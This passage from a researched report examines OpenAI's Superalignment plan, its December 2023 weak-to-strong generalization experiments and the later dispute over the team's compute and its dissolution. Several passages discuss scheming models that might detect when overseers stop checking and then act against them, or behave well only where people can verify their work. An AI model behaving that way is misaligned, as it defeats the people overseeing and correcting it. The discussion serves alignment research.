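The fifth assumption is that the first models able to automate alignment research will be only moderately superhuman. Under that assumption, the method might have to work on models with at most about 10,000 times (four orders of magnitude) the effective compute of a model at their supervisors' level. Effective compute is pretraining compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms.

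Leike's post uses the same figure and puts superintelligence more than ten orders of magnitude above human level. People would therefore have to align only a system within the first four, with techniques they had worked out themselves, and that system would find a way to cover the remaining six or more. He called the number a rough educated guess with sizeable error bars and explained how he thought they could reach it:

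| Source of the gain | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|
| Basic weak-to-strong training | 1 |
| Evaluation being easier than generation | 1 to 2 |
| Scalable oversight or other techniques | the remaining 1 to 2 |

Some data support the middle row. In OpenAI's work on InstructGPT, the contractors could judge answers from models with roughly 100 to 1,000 times more pretraining compute than models whose answers they could match themselves. Leike's other example was weak-to-strong generalization. He wrote that he probably wouldn't have thought of it, but that the team quickly saw it was worth pursuing once Burns proposed it. This is a fair example of recognizing a promising idea, but the automated researcher's supervisors would also have to judge whether an alignment method works, which is harder. The sum also assumes that each technique keeps its full gain when combined with the others, and Leike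 gives no evidence for this.

He was more worried about uneven skills. A model that outperforms alignment researchers at every relevant task will probably be far ahead of them at most by the time it catches up on the last one, so it might be more than four orders of magnitude away. Developers had no good way to control this, because they pretrained one big model and accepted whatever mix of skills came out.

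*Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* shares the worry that only a dangerously powerful AI could produce the key insights about alignment, so a moderately superhuman one wouldn't be enough. A researcher who commented on OpenAI's July announcement was more hopeful about the near term. He thought debate and similar methods were unlikely to scale indefinitely without major conceptual progress, but saw little sign yet that this would be a practical problem for modestly superhuman systems. If he is right, the plan's success depends less on current methods than on whether the systems aligned with them can make that conceptual progress.

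Finally, the plan assumes that nobody has to settle hard philosophical questions about human values before aligning the researcher well enough to avoid egregiously catastrophic outcomes. A commenter in the discussion *OpenAI superalignment weak to strong generalization* objected that the superhuman researcher will probably have to solve such problems. The commenter thought that learning to do so from human labels would be a very difficult case of weak-to-strong generalization, and didn't see how anyone could tell whether it had succeeded. Someone replied that solving these problems might not be necessary if people only use the researcher for uncontroversial goals such as life extension and making money.

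The reply helps only if people keep to those goals, and the four-step plan goes beyond them. In step 4, the researcher aligns vastly smarter systems, and somebody will have to decide what those systems should do when people's values conflict. The assumption is more plausible for step 2, because people can agree that a program shouldn't contain a backdoor without agreeing on a theory of human well-being. The plan leaves the philosophical questions for later, when people may have a trustworthy AI to help.

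### Combining it with scalable oversight

Weak-to-strong generalization takes the human labels as given and tries to make models generalize better from them, while scalable oversight tries to improve the labels. Burns told the February audience that if scalable oversight gets two-thirds of the way to aligning a model, generalization might cover the last third, or the other way round.

In his companion post, Leike wrote that either approach would be enough if it worked perfectly, but he expected to use both. He sketched eight combinations, most of which fall into a few groups:

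- People compare a model's outputs with help from an AI assistant. The team then uses weak-to-strong training on those comparisons to turn its strongest model into a reward model. It could do the same with people's judgments of debates between AI systems.
- An AI breaks a hard task into smaller ones until it can't divide them further, and a weak-to-strong reward model supervises the pieces.
- The team uses scalable oversight wherever it works and relies on generalization elsewhere, for example where judging an answer is no easier than producing it or where labels are very scarce.
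- The team trains a model with one approach and checks it with the other.

In the code example, reviewers might first use a critique model to find more of the backdoors, raising the accuracy of their labels from 85% to, say, 92%. Weak-to-strong training would start from these better labels, so the classifier would have fewer systematic mistakes to copy.

Leike had reason to like the last group, because he still disliked relying on generalization where people can't evaluate the results, which he now called a "leap of faith". No matter how much evidence people gather from other tasks, a superhuman model should be able to detect when they have stopped checking, and that would be a natural point for it to start acting against them. But he thought weak-to-strong generalization could be very useful for validating a model trained in another way, or for reducing the number of labels that scalable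 oversight needs.

As a validation tool, weak-to-strong generalization would be one of many consistency checks. A model's claims should agree with those of copies trained from human labels with weak-to-strong methods. They should also agree with the model's own critiques, its answers to reworded questions, and what interpretability shows about its internals. Each check makes lying harder, and Leike argued that with enough of them, lying consistently would take more ability than the best available models have.

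This argument works well for models that lie strategically, but less well for one that has simply learned to say what reviewers believe. Such a model doesn't have to keep track of lies. Copies trained on the same reviewers' labels may have learned the same mistaken beliefs, so they would confirm its answers. Interpretability is a more independent check because it doesn't rely on those labels.

Ansh thinks researchers should treat the two approaches as one research direction and compare them on the same tests. One of the post's proposals is to let a person ask the model to criticize two of its own answers before choosing between them, and to train a reward model only on the choices the person felt confident about. In another, a person divides a task among copies of a weaker model, and a stronger model learns to imitate the whole team. Adding noise to the team's answers might keep the stronger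 model from merely copying the team.

Such combinations were difficult to test at the time. Scalable oversight needs a weak model that can at least follow instructions, while generalization research is most interesting when the gap between the weak and strong models is large. The gap between a GPT-2-level model and GPT-4 is large, but a GPT-2-level model is far too weak to debate or write a useful critique.

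A commenter on Ansh's post also disagreed that the two approaches are equally good against a scheming model. The commenter expected some scalable oversight techniques to pass the test with the sabotaged copies, but thought no weak-to-strong technique could. If so, scalable oversight would be the more reliable defence against a model that behaves badly whenever it thinks nobody can check.

Ansh suggests another way to rely less on weak labels. Developers could train an AI with strong supervision in a field that people can judge well but that may be just as hard as alignment research, perhaps the design of secure cryptographic protocols. They would then hope that its good behaviour carries over to alignment research. The AI would have to generalize to a different subject, which Ansh expects to be easier than generalizing to work beyond its supervisors' ability. People could measure how well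 this works on pairs of fields where they know the answers. But a scheming model could probably tell the fields apart, and might behave well only in the ones that people can check.

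## The experiments of December 2023

The Superalignment team wanted to know whether labels from a less capable supervisor could bring out a more capable model's full abilities. No superhuman models existed to test this on, so Burns and colleagues used small language models in place of people to supervise larger ones. They chose tasks with known answers so that they could measure how well the larger models did.

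OpenAI released the paper on 14 December 2023, along with code for repeating the experiments and a $10 million programme of research grants. Weak-to-strong research began with this paper. All the language models in the experiments were base models with GPT-4's general architecture and pretraining data. GPT-4, the largest, took about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. The family doesn't include GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 themselves, so the paper's "GPT-2-level" supervisor is a small member of the GPT-4 family that is roughly comparable to GPT-2.

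### Three training runs and one score

Each experiment has three training runs:

1. The researchers finetune a small model on correct labels for part of the data. This is the weak supervisor. It then labels data it hasn't seen, and some of its labels are wrong.
2. They finetune a large base model on those labels, mistakes included. This is the strong student.
3. They finetune a copy of the same large model on correct labels. This is the strong ceiling, an estimate of how well the large model can do the task when it uses everything it knows.

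They then test all three models against correct answers and calculate the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor}}$$

A student that matches its supervisor scores 0, one that matches the ceiling scores 1, and one that does worse than its supervisor gets a negative score.

An experiment on images gives a simple example. The weak supervisor was AlexNet, an image recognition network from 2012 that Sutskever had helped to build. It had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, and it got 56.6% of them right. The student used DINO, a newer kind of network that had learned from images without any labels. The researchers left DINO itself unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on top of it. With AlexNet's labels, the student reached 60.7%. With correct labels it reached 63.7%, so

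$$\text{PGR} = \frac{60.7 - 56.6}{63.7 - 56.6} = \frac{4.1}{7.1} \approx 0.58.$$

AlexNet's labels recovered about 58% of the gap for the weaker version of DINO. A stronger version reached 64.2% accuracy with AlexNet's labels and 74.9% with correct ones, a PGR of about 42%. The stronger version was more accurate but had a lower PGR because it had more ability to elicit. PGR measures how well the labels elicit what a model can do, so a high PGR doesn't mean that the model is accurate enough to trust. PGR is also unreliable when the gap is small. If the ceiling is two points above the supervisor, an error of one point in the student's measured accuracy changes the PGR by 50 points.

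While developing their methods, the researchers repeatedly checked the results against correct answers. This could have led them to methods that suited only these tests, so they kept GPT-4 and about half of the language datasets out of development. That was a sensible precaution, but people supervising a superhuman model would have no correct answers to use when developing their methods.

### Language, chess and human preferences

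The largest group of tasks consisted of 22 standard language datasets, covering subjects such as ethics, common sense, logical inference and the sentiment of a text. Burns and colleagues turned them into yes-or-no questions. For example, they split a multiple-choice science question into separate questions about whether each candidate answer was correct. They balanced the number of yes and no answers, so guessing would get 50%. The supervisor's labels were probabilities, such as a 70% chance that the answer is yes.

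The students almost always beat their supervisors. Even with the weakest supervisors and students many orders of magnitude larger, the PGR was above 20%, and for the largest students it was often above 50%. In their February 2024 talk, Burns and colleagues gave an example in which a GPT-2-level model gets about 62% of answers right and GPT-4 gets about 90% when each learns from correct labels. According to the paper's summary, GPT-4 typically recovers about half of such a gap, which would bring its accuracy to 76% in this example. For the smallest supervisor, the median PGR was lower, at about 25%.

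For a given supervisor, PGR also rose as the student model got larger. The plan depends on this trend because human supervisors' ability will stay about the same while models improve.

Chess showed the opposite trend. The researchers took puzzles from the website Lichess, gave the model the moves leading up to each position, and asked it for the best next move. The weak supervisor was trained on 50,000 puzzles and then labelled another 50,000 for the student, using the move to which it assigned the highest probability. When supervisor and student were close in size, PGR could exceed 40%. With the smallest supervisors it was close to zero, and for a given supervisor it fell as the student grew.

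When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, finetuning on its labels sometimes made the student worse at the chess task than it had been before. Base models from the GPT-4 family can already play chess, since their pretraining data included games by players rated 1800 or higher. PGR compares the student only with its supervisor and its ceiling, so it can be positive even when the weak labels have made the student worse.

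The remaining language-model task was reward modelling, the closest of the tasks to how companies align their models. Burns and colleagues used the private data on which OpenAI trained ChatGPT's reward models. Each item contains a conversation and two possible replies, and the model has to predict which reply a human labeller preferred. The student usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. Even when the student and supervisor were fairly close in size, the PGR was almost never above 20%.

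The gain is tiny, about one percentage point of accuracy. The accuracies plotted for this task range only from about 60% to 72%, perhaps because labellers often disagree about which reply is better, and the gain is a tenth of that 12-point gap.

### Trying to get more out of the student

The researchers then looked for ways to improve on plain finetuning. They found three that helped, but none of them worked on every task.

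| Method | Language datasets | Chess | Reward modelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary confidence loss | large gains at wide gaps | no result reported | no help |
| Bootstrapping | small gains | large gains at wide gaps | no help |
| Generative finetuning | no result reported | no result reported | gain of 10 to 20 points |

The auxiliary confidence loss changes what the student learns from each example. Plain finetuning moves the student's prediction towards the supervisor's label, even when the student had a better answer. The new loss also rewards the student for sticking to its own answer. Write $f(x)$ for the student's predicted probability of a yes on question $x$, and $f_w(x)$ for the weak supervisor's. The loss is

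$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}\big(f(x), f_w(x)\big) + \alpha\,\text{CE}\big(f(x), \hat f_t(x)\big).$$

CE is cross-entropy, a standard measure of how far a prediction is from its target. $\hat f_t(x)$ is the student's own prediction, rounded to 1 if $f(x)$ is above a threshold $t$ and to 0 otherwise. The weight on the student's own answer, $\alpha$, starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the rest. The loss is equivalent to training the student towards a single target, $(1-\alpha) f_w(x) + \alpha \hat f_t(x)$.

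Suppose the supervisor gives a 30% chance that the answer is yes, while the student gives 90%. Plain finetuning would pull the student towards 0.3. With $\alpha = 0.75$ and a threshold of 0.5, the student's prediction rounds up to 1, and the target becomes

$$0.25 \times 0.3 + 0.75 \times 1 = 0.825.$$

The student now stays close to its original answer. A student that had started at 0.6 would have the same target, so it would become more confident in its answer instead of moving toward the supervisor's. The calculation is the same whether or not the student is right, so it can either protect the student from the supervisor's mistake or preserve the student's own.

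With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this loss raised the median PGR on the language datasets from about 25% to nearly 80%. In the example with accuracies of 62% and 90%, the student would get 84% of answers right instead of 69%. In OpenAI's announcement, Burns and colleagues put the resulting model's performance between that of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. On some datasets, GPT-4 recovered almost its full performance with a supervisor that got about 60% of answers right.

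The loss slightly hurt smaller students, presumably because fewer of their own answers were good. It also worsened results on two or three of the 22 datasets. These tended to be ones where larger models did worse than smaller ones even with correct labels.

The threshold may cause problems outside these tests. The researchers adjusted it so that exactly half of each batch of examples rounded up to yes, which makes sense when half of the correct answers are yes. When the proportion is different, they recommend estimating it from the weak labels. But a reviewer looking for backdoors in code might expect only one program in a thousand to have one, and weak labels could easily misestimate that rate. Simpler losses of the same kind did badly when one answer was much more common than the other.

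The team also tested bootstrapping, the old idea of aligning ever stronger systems in a chain. A small model labels data for a slightly larger one, which then labels new data for a still larger one. Burns and colleagues used two intermediate models between the weak supervisor and the final student. On chess, weak supervision had worked well only when the student was not much larger than its supervisor. With bootstrapping, the student's accuracy kept rising with its size instead of levelling off.

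On the other tasks, PGR hadn't fallen as the gap widened, so the researchers saw less reason to expect small steps to help. The results only modestly support the chain in OpenAI's plan, because the experiment passed labels from model to model using the same training method each time, whereas the plan relied on each system to invent better methods for the next.

Generative finetuning was the only one of the three to help with reward modelling. Before training the student on weak labels, the researchers finetuned it to predict the text of the ChatGPT conversations. They left out the human preferences and included the replies that labellers had ranked worst, so the student couldn't simply learn which replies people liked. The aim was to make the subject more salient, or prominent, in the model's internal representations. The finetuning raised PGR by about 10 to 20 points. It also improves a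 model trained on correct labels, so Burns and colleagues finetuned the ceiling model in the same way to keep the comparison fair.

The student may still have had indirect help. People or stronger models had written some of the replies, so the text could have shown it what better answers look like. The researchers suggested repeating the test with replies from weaker models only.

Several other plausible ideas mostly didn't help, though the team didn't tune them carefully. Training only on the labels the supervisor was most confident about helped when about 60% of the labels were correct, but not when 70% to 80% were. Standard techniques for limiting how much finetuning changes a model brought no significant gain. Neither did rewarding the student for giving the same answer when a question was reworded. This last result matters for the wider project because the team hoped to use consistency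 as one sign of the right generalization when it didn't know the answers. Consistency could still be useful as a check, even though rewarding it didn't improve training in this test.

### When the student copies its supervisor

The students' main problem was that they learned some of the supervisor's mistakes, and Burns and colleagues could see this happen during training. When the gap between supervisor and student was wide, the student's accuracy, measured against the correct answers, often rose and then fell well before the student had seen all the data once. Models normally overfit by memorizing particular examples after seeing them several times, but these students were overfitting to a pattern in the supervisor's mistakes.

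On the language datasets, stopping training at the best moment would have raised PGR by 15 points compared with training to the end. On reward modelling, the gain was about 5 points, and combining early stopping with generative finetuning took PGR to between 30% and 40%. But the researchers found the best moment by looking at the correct answers, which they called cheating. When they used only weak labels to choose the stopping point on the language datasets, PGR was 10 points lower than with the correct answers. Theory also supports early stopping, since the error bounds in *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) imply that the student should avoid excessive training on weak labels.

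A more direct way to detect copying is to count how often the student and supervisor give the same answer. If the supervisor gets 70% right and the student is perfect, they will agree on 70% of yes-or-no questions. Agreement above 70% means the student is repeating some of the supervisor's errors. With plain finetuning, agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. The confidence loss lowered agreement, mostly on the questions the supervisor got wrong, which suggests that the method works as intended, by making the student copy fewer errors.

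Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller ones did. Burns and colleagues hadn't expected this, since a larger model should be better at fitting any labels. They suggest that pretrained models may have trouble reproducing the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least with limited data. The result is a weak basis for predicting whether models would copy the mistakes of human supervisors, because language models have had far more opportunity to learn human mistakes.

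Weak labels could improve the student's internal representation of the task even when its answers were poor. The researchers tested this with a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations. On a selection of language datasets, a probe trained on correct labels got 72% of answers right using the base model's activations and 78% using those of a model already finetuned on weak labels. Full finetuning on correct labels got 82%. Finetuning on weak labels had therefore made the right answers easier to extract, but extracting them still required correct labels, which people won't have for superhuman work. A probe that didn't need correct labels might be a better method than finetuning.

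The team also tested how much the kind of mistake matters. In one experiment with science questions, each supervisor saw only some of the information available to its student, so the student could reproduce the supervisor's predictions exactly. These students barely improved on their supervisors. When the researchers instead used equally accurate labels with random errors, the students did much better than the labels. Other tests put the wrong labels on particular kinds of question, again keeping the overall accuracy the same. The student picked up the pattern especially fast when all the wrong labels were on the longest questions. Systematic errors can therefore do more damage than random ones even when the labels are equally accurate.

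Leaving out the examples that people can't judge would avoid many of these errors. Burns and colleagues tried this by training models on correct labels for easy examples only. In chess, models trained on puzzles with difficulty ratings up to 800 beat the untrained model on average, but on puzzles rated 2000 or higher they did no better, and sometimes slightly worse. Large models trained on easy language examples often did well, although adding harder examples generally improved accuracy. Reliable labels on easy cases are therefore useful, but the chess result suggests that a plan that depends on people labelling only what they understand could fail on harder problems.

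In the most worrying test, the researchers made the supervisor's labels trivial to copy. They added a sentence to every question giving the supervisor's verdict and asking what the student thought, so the student could match its training labels perfectly by repeating the verdict. Average PGR for plain finetuning fell from about 0.2 to 0.002, nearly eliminating weak-to-strong generalization. With the confidence loss, it fell from about 0.8 to 0.046, although the loss still helped on several tasks.

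This is an extreme case, because no real training set would print the reviewer's verdict next to each program. But a superhuman model trained on human writing might predict the verdict almost as well as if it were printed. Burns and colleagues call this problem imitation saliency and list it as one of two main disanalogies between their experiments and the real task. A future model will probably be good at predicting what people think and say, while GPT-4's pretraining did not specifically teach it how a much smaller language model goes wrong. Their results may therefore be too optimistic, and the test with the printed verdicts shows how much performance could be lost.

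### Knowledge the student had already seen

The other main disanalogy is pretraining leakage. GPT-4's pretraining data contained an enormous amount of text by people who could do the tasks in these experiments, very probably including simple science questions much like those in one of the datasets. A student that seems to go beyond its supervisor may only be recalling human answers. A superhuman model would have no human answers to recall for work that no human can do. It might learn such work through its own trial and error, and this latent knowledge could be harder to elicit.

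Another experiment supports this concern. For seven of the language datasets, the researchers prompted the models with a written instruction and five correctly answered examples, without any finetuning. For the largest models, this worked about as well as finetuning on correct labels for many of the tasks. GPT-4 evidently needed little more than an indication of which task to do. When the five examples had weak labels instead, the largest models still matched or beat plain weak-to-strong finetuning, though finetuning with the confidence loss generally did better.

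The PGR figures may therefore overstate the weak supervisor's contribution. If a model can already answer science questions, even poor labels can point it to the right task, and the confidence loss, which encourages it to favor its own answers, will then work very well. The loss would be much less likely to help on a task that the model couldn't already do. This is consistent with the argument for elicitation, which assumes that the model has the knowledge, but the best results come from tasks where that assumption is easiest to satisfy.

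The AlexNet experiment was meant to answer this objection. DINO's pretraining had contained no image labels, so the student couldn't have seen anyone perform the classification task. Its PGR was still roughly 40% to 60%. As Burns and colleagues argue, weak labels can evidently elicit knowledge that a model has never seen people express. But sorting photographs into familiar categories is very different from judging alignment research, and the categories are visible in the images. The experiment shows that weak-to-strong generalization doesn't require leakage, but not how much leakage helped on the language datasets.

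The experiments simplified the problem in other ways. Most tasks involved choosing between two answers, and the models had to respond without writing out any reasoning first. An automated researcher would produce long pieces of work and might reason for a long time about each one.

### What the weak reward-modelling result meant for the plan

The team hoped to turn weak-to-strong classifiers into reward models for the automated researcher, but the method did worst on reward modelling.

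Suppose that the code reviewers label 85% of programs correctly and that a strong model trained on correct labels would get 99% right. At the 80% PGR of the best language results, a classifier trained on the reviewers' labels would reach about 96% and make 380 mistakes in 10,000 programs. At the 10% PGR typical of reward modelling, it would make 1,360, compared with the reviewers' 1,500. Training the automated researcher against the classifier at 10% PGR would be only slightly better than training it against the reviewers.

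Burns and colleagues never trained another model against these reward models and left that test for future work, so even a much better score wouldn't have settled the matter.

The poor result was also evidence about RLHF, because training a strong reward model directly on a weaker supervisor's judgments is roughly what companies would be doing if they kept using RLHF on superhuman systems. In the introduction to the December paper, the researchers concluded that RLHF without further work "will likely scale poorly" to such systems. They changed "will likely" to "may" in the version they published at a machine learning conference in July 2024. The weaker wording fits the evidence better, since a small language model's errors differ from a person's and the ChatGPT data covers only one kind of judgment. But the result did support the team's basic rationale, that current training methods probably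 wouldn't be enough.

The researchers didn't know why reward modelling was so much harder than the language tasks, and the implications for the new method depend on the reason. They guessed that base models have no salient concept of which reply a ChatGPT labeller would prefer. This is plausible because these preferences combine accuracy, tone, length and OpenAI's instructions to its labellers. The gain from generative finetuning also fits. If the guess is right, a simpler concept, such as whether a statement is true, might be easier to elicit. The team could then build its classifiers for honesty and safety even if it never managed to predict general preferences.

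The less comfortable explanation is that the language datasets were unusually easy for GPT-4 because its pretraining data contained so many similar questions. In that case, the reward modelling results are the better guide to performance on new and difficult work. Burns and colleagues had no experiment that could distinguish between the two explanations. Such an experiment would need to apply a clear concept, such as honesty or code security, to questions unlike anything in the pretraining data, with correct answers available for scoring.

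By February 2024, the team still had no satisfactory method for reward models. It might be able to use weak-to-strong classifiers as an extra check, or start from better labels produced with scalable oversight. But neither approach would let it simply train an automated researcher on human judgments and rely on generalization for the rest.

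## The compute dispute and the end of the team, July 2023 to August 2024

OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team in May 2024, about ten months into its planned four years, after both of its leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, said the team had been struggling to get enough compute, and press reports have since claimed that OpenAI never delivered the compute it promised in July 2023. Whether OpenAI broke that promise depends partly on how the promise is interpreted.

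### What OpenAI promised

In the opening paragraph of its 5 July 2023 announcement, OpenAI said it was starting a new team and dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it repeated the pledge, saying it was dedicating the same 20% "over the next four years to solving the problem of superintelligence alignment".

The most natural reading is that "to date" fixes the amount, so OpenAI would devote a fifth of the compute it had secured by July 2023 to alignment over four years. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches new team to tackle superintelligence alignment* describes the pledge this way, as 20% of "today's secured computing power". But in the second version, "over the next four years" comes right after "secured to date", and some readers thought it described when the compute would be secured. The South China Morning Post reported that OpenAI was dedicating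 20% of the compute "it has secured over the next four years". The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN 14* said only that the team had 20% of OpenAI's compute. Someone who read only that might expect the team's compute to grow with the company's.

"Secured" is also vague. AI companies often sign contracts for computing capacity long before it exists, so the July 2023 total may have included processors that OpenAI couldn't hand over in the first year because they weren't running yet.

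It was also unclear how the pledge applied over time. Because processors can be used year after year, a fifth of the compute could mean a fifth of the processors for as long as the programme lasted, or a fixed amount of computation for the team to use up.

The team apparently never found out what the 20% meant. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, a report for the business magazine Fortune, cites a person familiar with the team's work who said there was never a clear way to calculate it. It might have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or even 1% or 2% a year for three years, with most of the compute arriving in the fourth.

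These readings lead to very different amounts. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute in July 2023, had 100 units to use in the first year, and the yearly amount then doubled each year. These numbers are invented only for comparison.

| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 (100 units) | Year 2 (200) | Year 3 (400) | Year 4 (800) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the July 2023 amount, spread evenly | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
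| 20% of the July 2023 amount, mostly in year 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 20 |
| 20% of the July 2023 amount in every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 20% of each year's compute | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 300 |

The most generous reading gives alignment 15 times as much compute as the narrowest. Under the first reading, OpenAI could spend 5 of its 400 units, or 1.25%, on alignment in the third year of this example and still be on schedule. That would surprise many people who remember the pledge as "20% of OpenAI's compute".

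There was a technical case for using most of the compute late, because the plan needed it mainly to run copies of an automated researcher that didn't exist yet. A team of about 20 people still working out its training methods didn't obviously need a fifth of a large AI company's processors in its first year. But a promise to provide most of the compute in the fourth year is easy to make, and outsiders can't check it until then.

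It is also unclear who was supposed to get the compute. The announcement's opening paragraph suggests it was for the new team, but the later passage dedicates it to the problem of aligning superintelligence. There, OpenAI called the team its "chief basic research bet" but said it expected many teams to contribute, including by scaling up new methods for deployment. If the pledge covered the whole company's effort, compute that other teams spent on the problem would count towards it.

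In July 2023 this distinction may not have seemed important. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) reports that, according to Leike, most of OpenAI's previous alignment team had joined the new one, so there can't have been much alignment research left elsewhere in the company. He also wrote that "20% of compute is not a small amount".

OpenAI set one limit on what could count toward the 20%. It wrote that the new team's work came in addition to existing work on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT, which suggests that ordinary product safety was excluded. The boundary is still unclear, because if OpenAI trains its next product with an improved form of human feedback, it could call the training run either product development or the scaling up of an alignment method. Counting a few such runs as alignment would let the company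 claim to be much closer to 20% without giving the Superalignment team any compute.

### What the team reportedly received

Kahn published his report on 21 May 2024, a few days after the team ended. About half a dozen people who knew the team's work spoke to him anonymously. They said the team got its compute through OpenAI's regular budget, which the company reassesses every quarter, and that its total never came close to 20%.

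OpenAI researchers who need more processors between budget meetings can ask for what the company calls flex compute. According to the sources, OpenAI's leaders routinely rejected such requests from the Superalignment team. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and other executives, including chief technology officer Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. One source said the shortage had prevented the team from pursuing its more ambitious ideas.

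The refusals are the strongest part of the report because they matter however the pledge is interpreted. The team already had research it wanted to run, and the company refused its requests for compute while the team's budget was still far below 20%.

All of Kahn's sources agreed that the team never got anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured as of July 2023. This shortfall is harder to interpret because the team existed for only about ten and a half months. If OpenAI had meant to spread the 20 units in the example evenly over four years, the team would have been due a little over 4 of them by mid-May 2024, so it could have been on schedule while still far short of 20.

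The New Yorker published a more specific figure in April 2026, in an investigation of OpenAI. According to a summary by the technology newsletter Tech Brew, the magazine reported that the team got only around 1% to 2% of OpenAI's computing power, on the oldest hardware.

If the reported 1% to 2% refers to the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, the team got 1 or 2 of the 100 units, less than half of what an even spread would have given it by May. If it refers to the compute OpenAI was using at the time, an even spread of 5 units a year would match it only if the company's yearly compute had already grown to between 250 and 500 units. An AI company could grow that much in under a year, but that would be very fast. The reported figure therefore probably falls short of the pledge unless most of the compute was meant to arrive at the end. Nobody can test whether it would have arrived then,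 because OpenAI closed the team before the first year was over.

The detail about old hardware could mean the share was even smaller. If the figure counts processors, and the team's old ones each did a third as much work as the rest, 2% of the processors would have done about 0.7% of the computation. Old processors can be adequate for small experiments but are a bigger handicap for experiments on the largest models. The weak-to-strong work needed those experiments because it studied wide gaps between supervisor and student.

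OpenAI has said very little about any of this. It didn't respond to Kahn's requests for comment, and neither did McGrew or Murati. Quartz, which summarized Kahn's report without adding new reporting, got no immediate reply either. Tech Brew's summary of the New Yorker article includes no answer from OpenAI on the 1% to 2% figure. Altman told the magazine that he felt little affinity with traditional work on AI safety, but that the company would keep doing safety projects, "or at least safety-adjacent projects". Neither remark addresses the pledge. OpenAI is the one party that could easily correct the figures if they are wrong, though its silence doesn't confirm them.

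Kahn's sources stayed anonymous because some feared for their jobs and others for their shares in the company. People leaving OpenAI had to sign an agreement not to criticize it. If they refused, they would lose equity they had already earned, and if they signed and later broke the agreement, the company could take that equity back. After the news site Vox reported these terms, Altman said he hadn't known about the provision and was "genuinely embarrassed". He added that OpenAI had never used it to take back anyone's equity and was changing the paperwork.

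The threat makes it more believable that people with real knowledge would talk only in private, but the claims are still hard to check. Kahn's report includes no budget documents, and people who knew the team's work well enough to describe its budget may also have shared its frustrations.

### What witnesses said under oath

Several of the people involved later testified under oath in the lawsuit Elon Musk filed against OpenAI in 2024. According to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026), Musk accused Altman, OpenAI, its president Greg Brockman and Microsoft of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission. The trial began in Oakland in April 2026.

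Ilya Sutskever testified on 11 May that the Superalignment team had been doing the most important work at OpenAI "for the long term", according to AI News' *Ilya Sutskever stands by his role in Sam Altman's OpenAI ouster* (2026). This is good evidence of how the team's former co-leader ranked its work, though he had an obvious reason to rank it highly. It isn't evidence of how many processors the team received.

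Rosie Campbell, who joined OpenAI in 2021 and worked on its AGI readiness team, gave evidence on the company's priorities. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is OpenAI's term for a system about as capable as people across most kinds of work.) She described the company she joined as very research-focused. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reports that she and a former board member told the court that OpenAI's push to bring products to market had compromised its commitment to safety. Campbell left in 2024 after OpenAI disbanded her team too. Her account fits the claim that safety research was losing the competition for resources, but she worked on a different team, so her evidence bears less directly on Superalignment's budget.

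KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* reports that the judge accepted the advisory jury's verdict for OpenAI and dismissed Musk's claims. The lawsuit was about OpenAI's nonprofit mission and its shift toward profit, so the verdict doesn't settle whether the company kept its promise to the Superalignment team.

### The board crisis of November 2023

Much more of the testimony concerns Altman's firing as chief executive, which led to the team losing Sutskever, its most influential member. The board of the OpenAI nonprofit fired Altman on 17 November 2023. Sutskever was on the board and had helped bring about the firing.

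In a sworn deposition on 1 October 2025, published as *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, Sutskever confirmed that he had written a 52-page memo about Altman for the three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who had asked him for it after earlier discussions. On the first page, he accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying, undermining his executives and setting them against one another. Sutskever thought the directors should fire Altman. He sent the memo as a disappearing email because he worried that it would leak, and he kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

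The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that Sutskever said at the trial he had spent about a year gathering the evidence. He and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time". He also said Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including the creation of safe AGI.

At least one of the memo's complaints concerned safety procedures. Sutskever accused Altman of lying to Murati about what a colleague, Jason Kwon, thought about the deployment safety board, which reviewed models before release. In the deposition, Sutskever acknowledged that he had heard this from Murati and had never asked Kwon about it. He also didn't know whether the model in question, GPT-4 Turbo, had gone through the safety board's review. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this".

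This dispute was about honesty and about how OpenAI released a product. It shows that Sutskever distrusted Altman on matters related to safety, but it is weak evidence that the board fired Altman over the Superalignment team's compute.

The board reversed Altman's firing within days. Most of OpenAI's staff had rebelled, and executives had told the board that the company would be destroyed if he didn't return. In his deposition, Sutskever recalled Toner replying that letting this happen would be consistent with OpenAI's mission. He said he could imagine agreeing in extreme circumstances, but at that point his answer was definitely no. According to Fortune (2026), he testified at the trial that, to try to save the company, he signed a letter supporting Altman's return. He also said publicly that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions, and he voted to reinstate Altman.

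Sutskever later called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. He and several other directors who had backed the firing left the board when Altman returned.

For the Superalignment team, the important consequence was that Sutskever stopped working. Some reports said he led the team remotely during the following months, but Kahn's sources said he never returned to work at OpenAI after Altman's reinstatement, had no access to the team's work and played no part in directing it after Thanksgiving. He remained an employee until May. His absence left Leike leading the team alone when it published the weak-to-strong paper on 14 December, less than four weeks after the firing.

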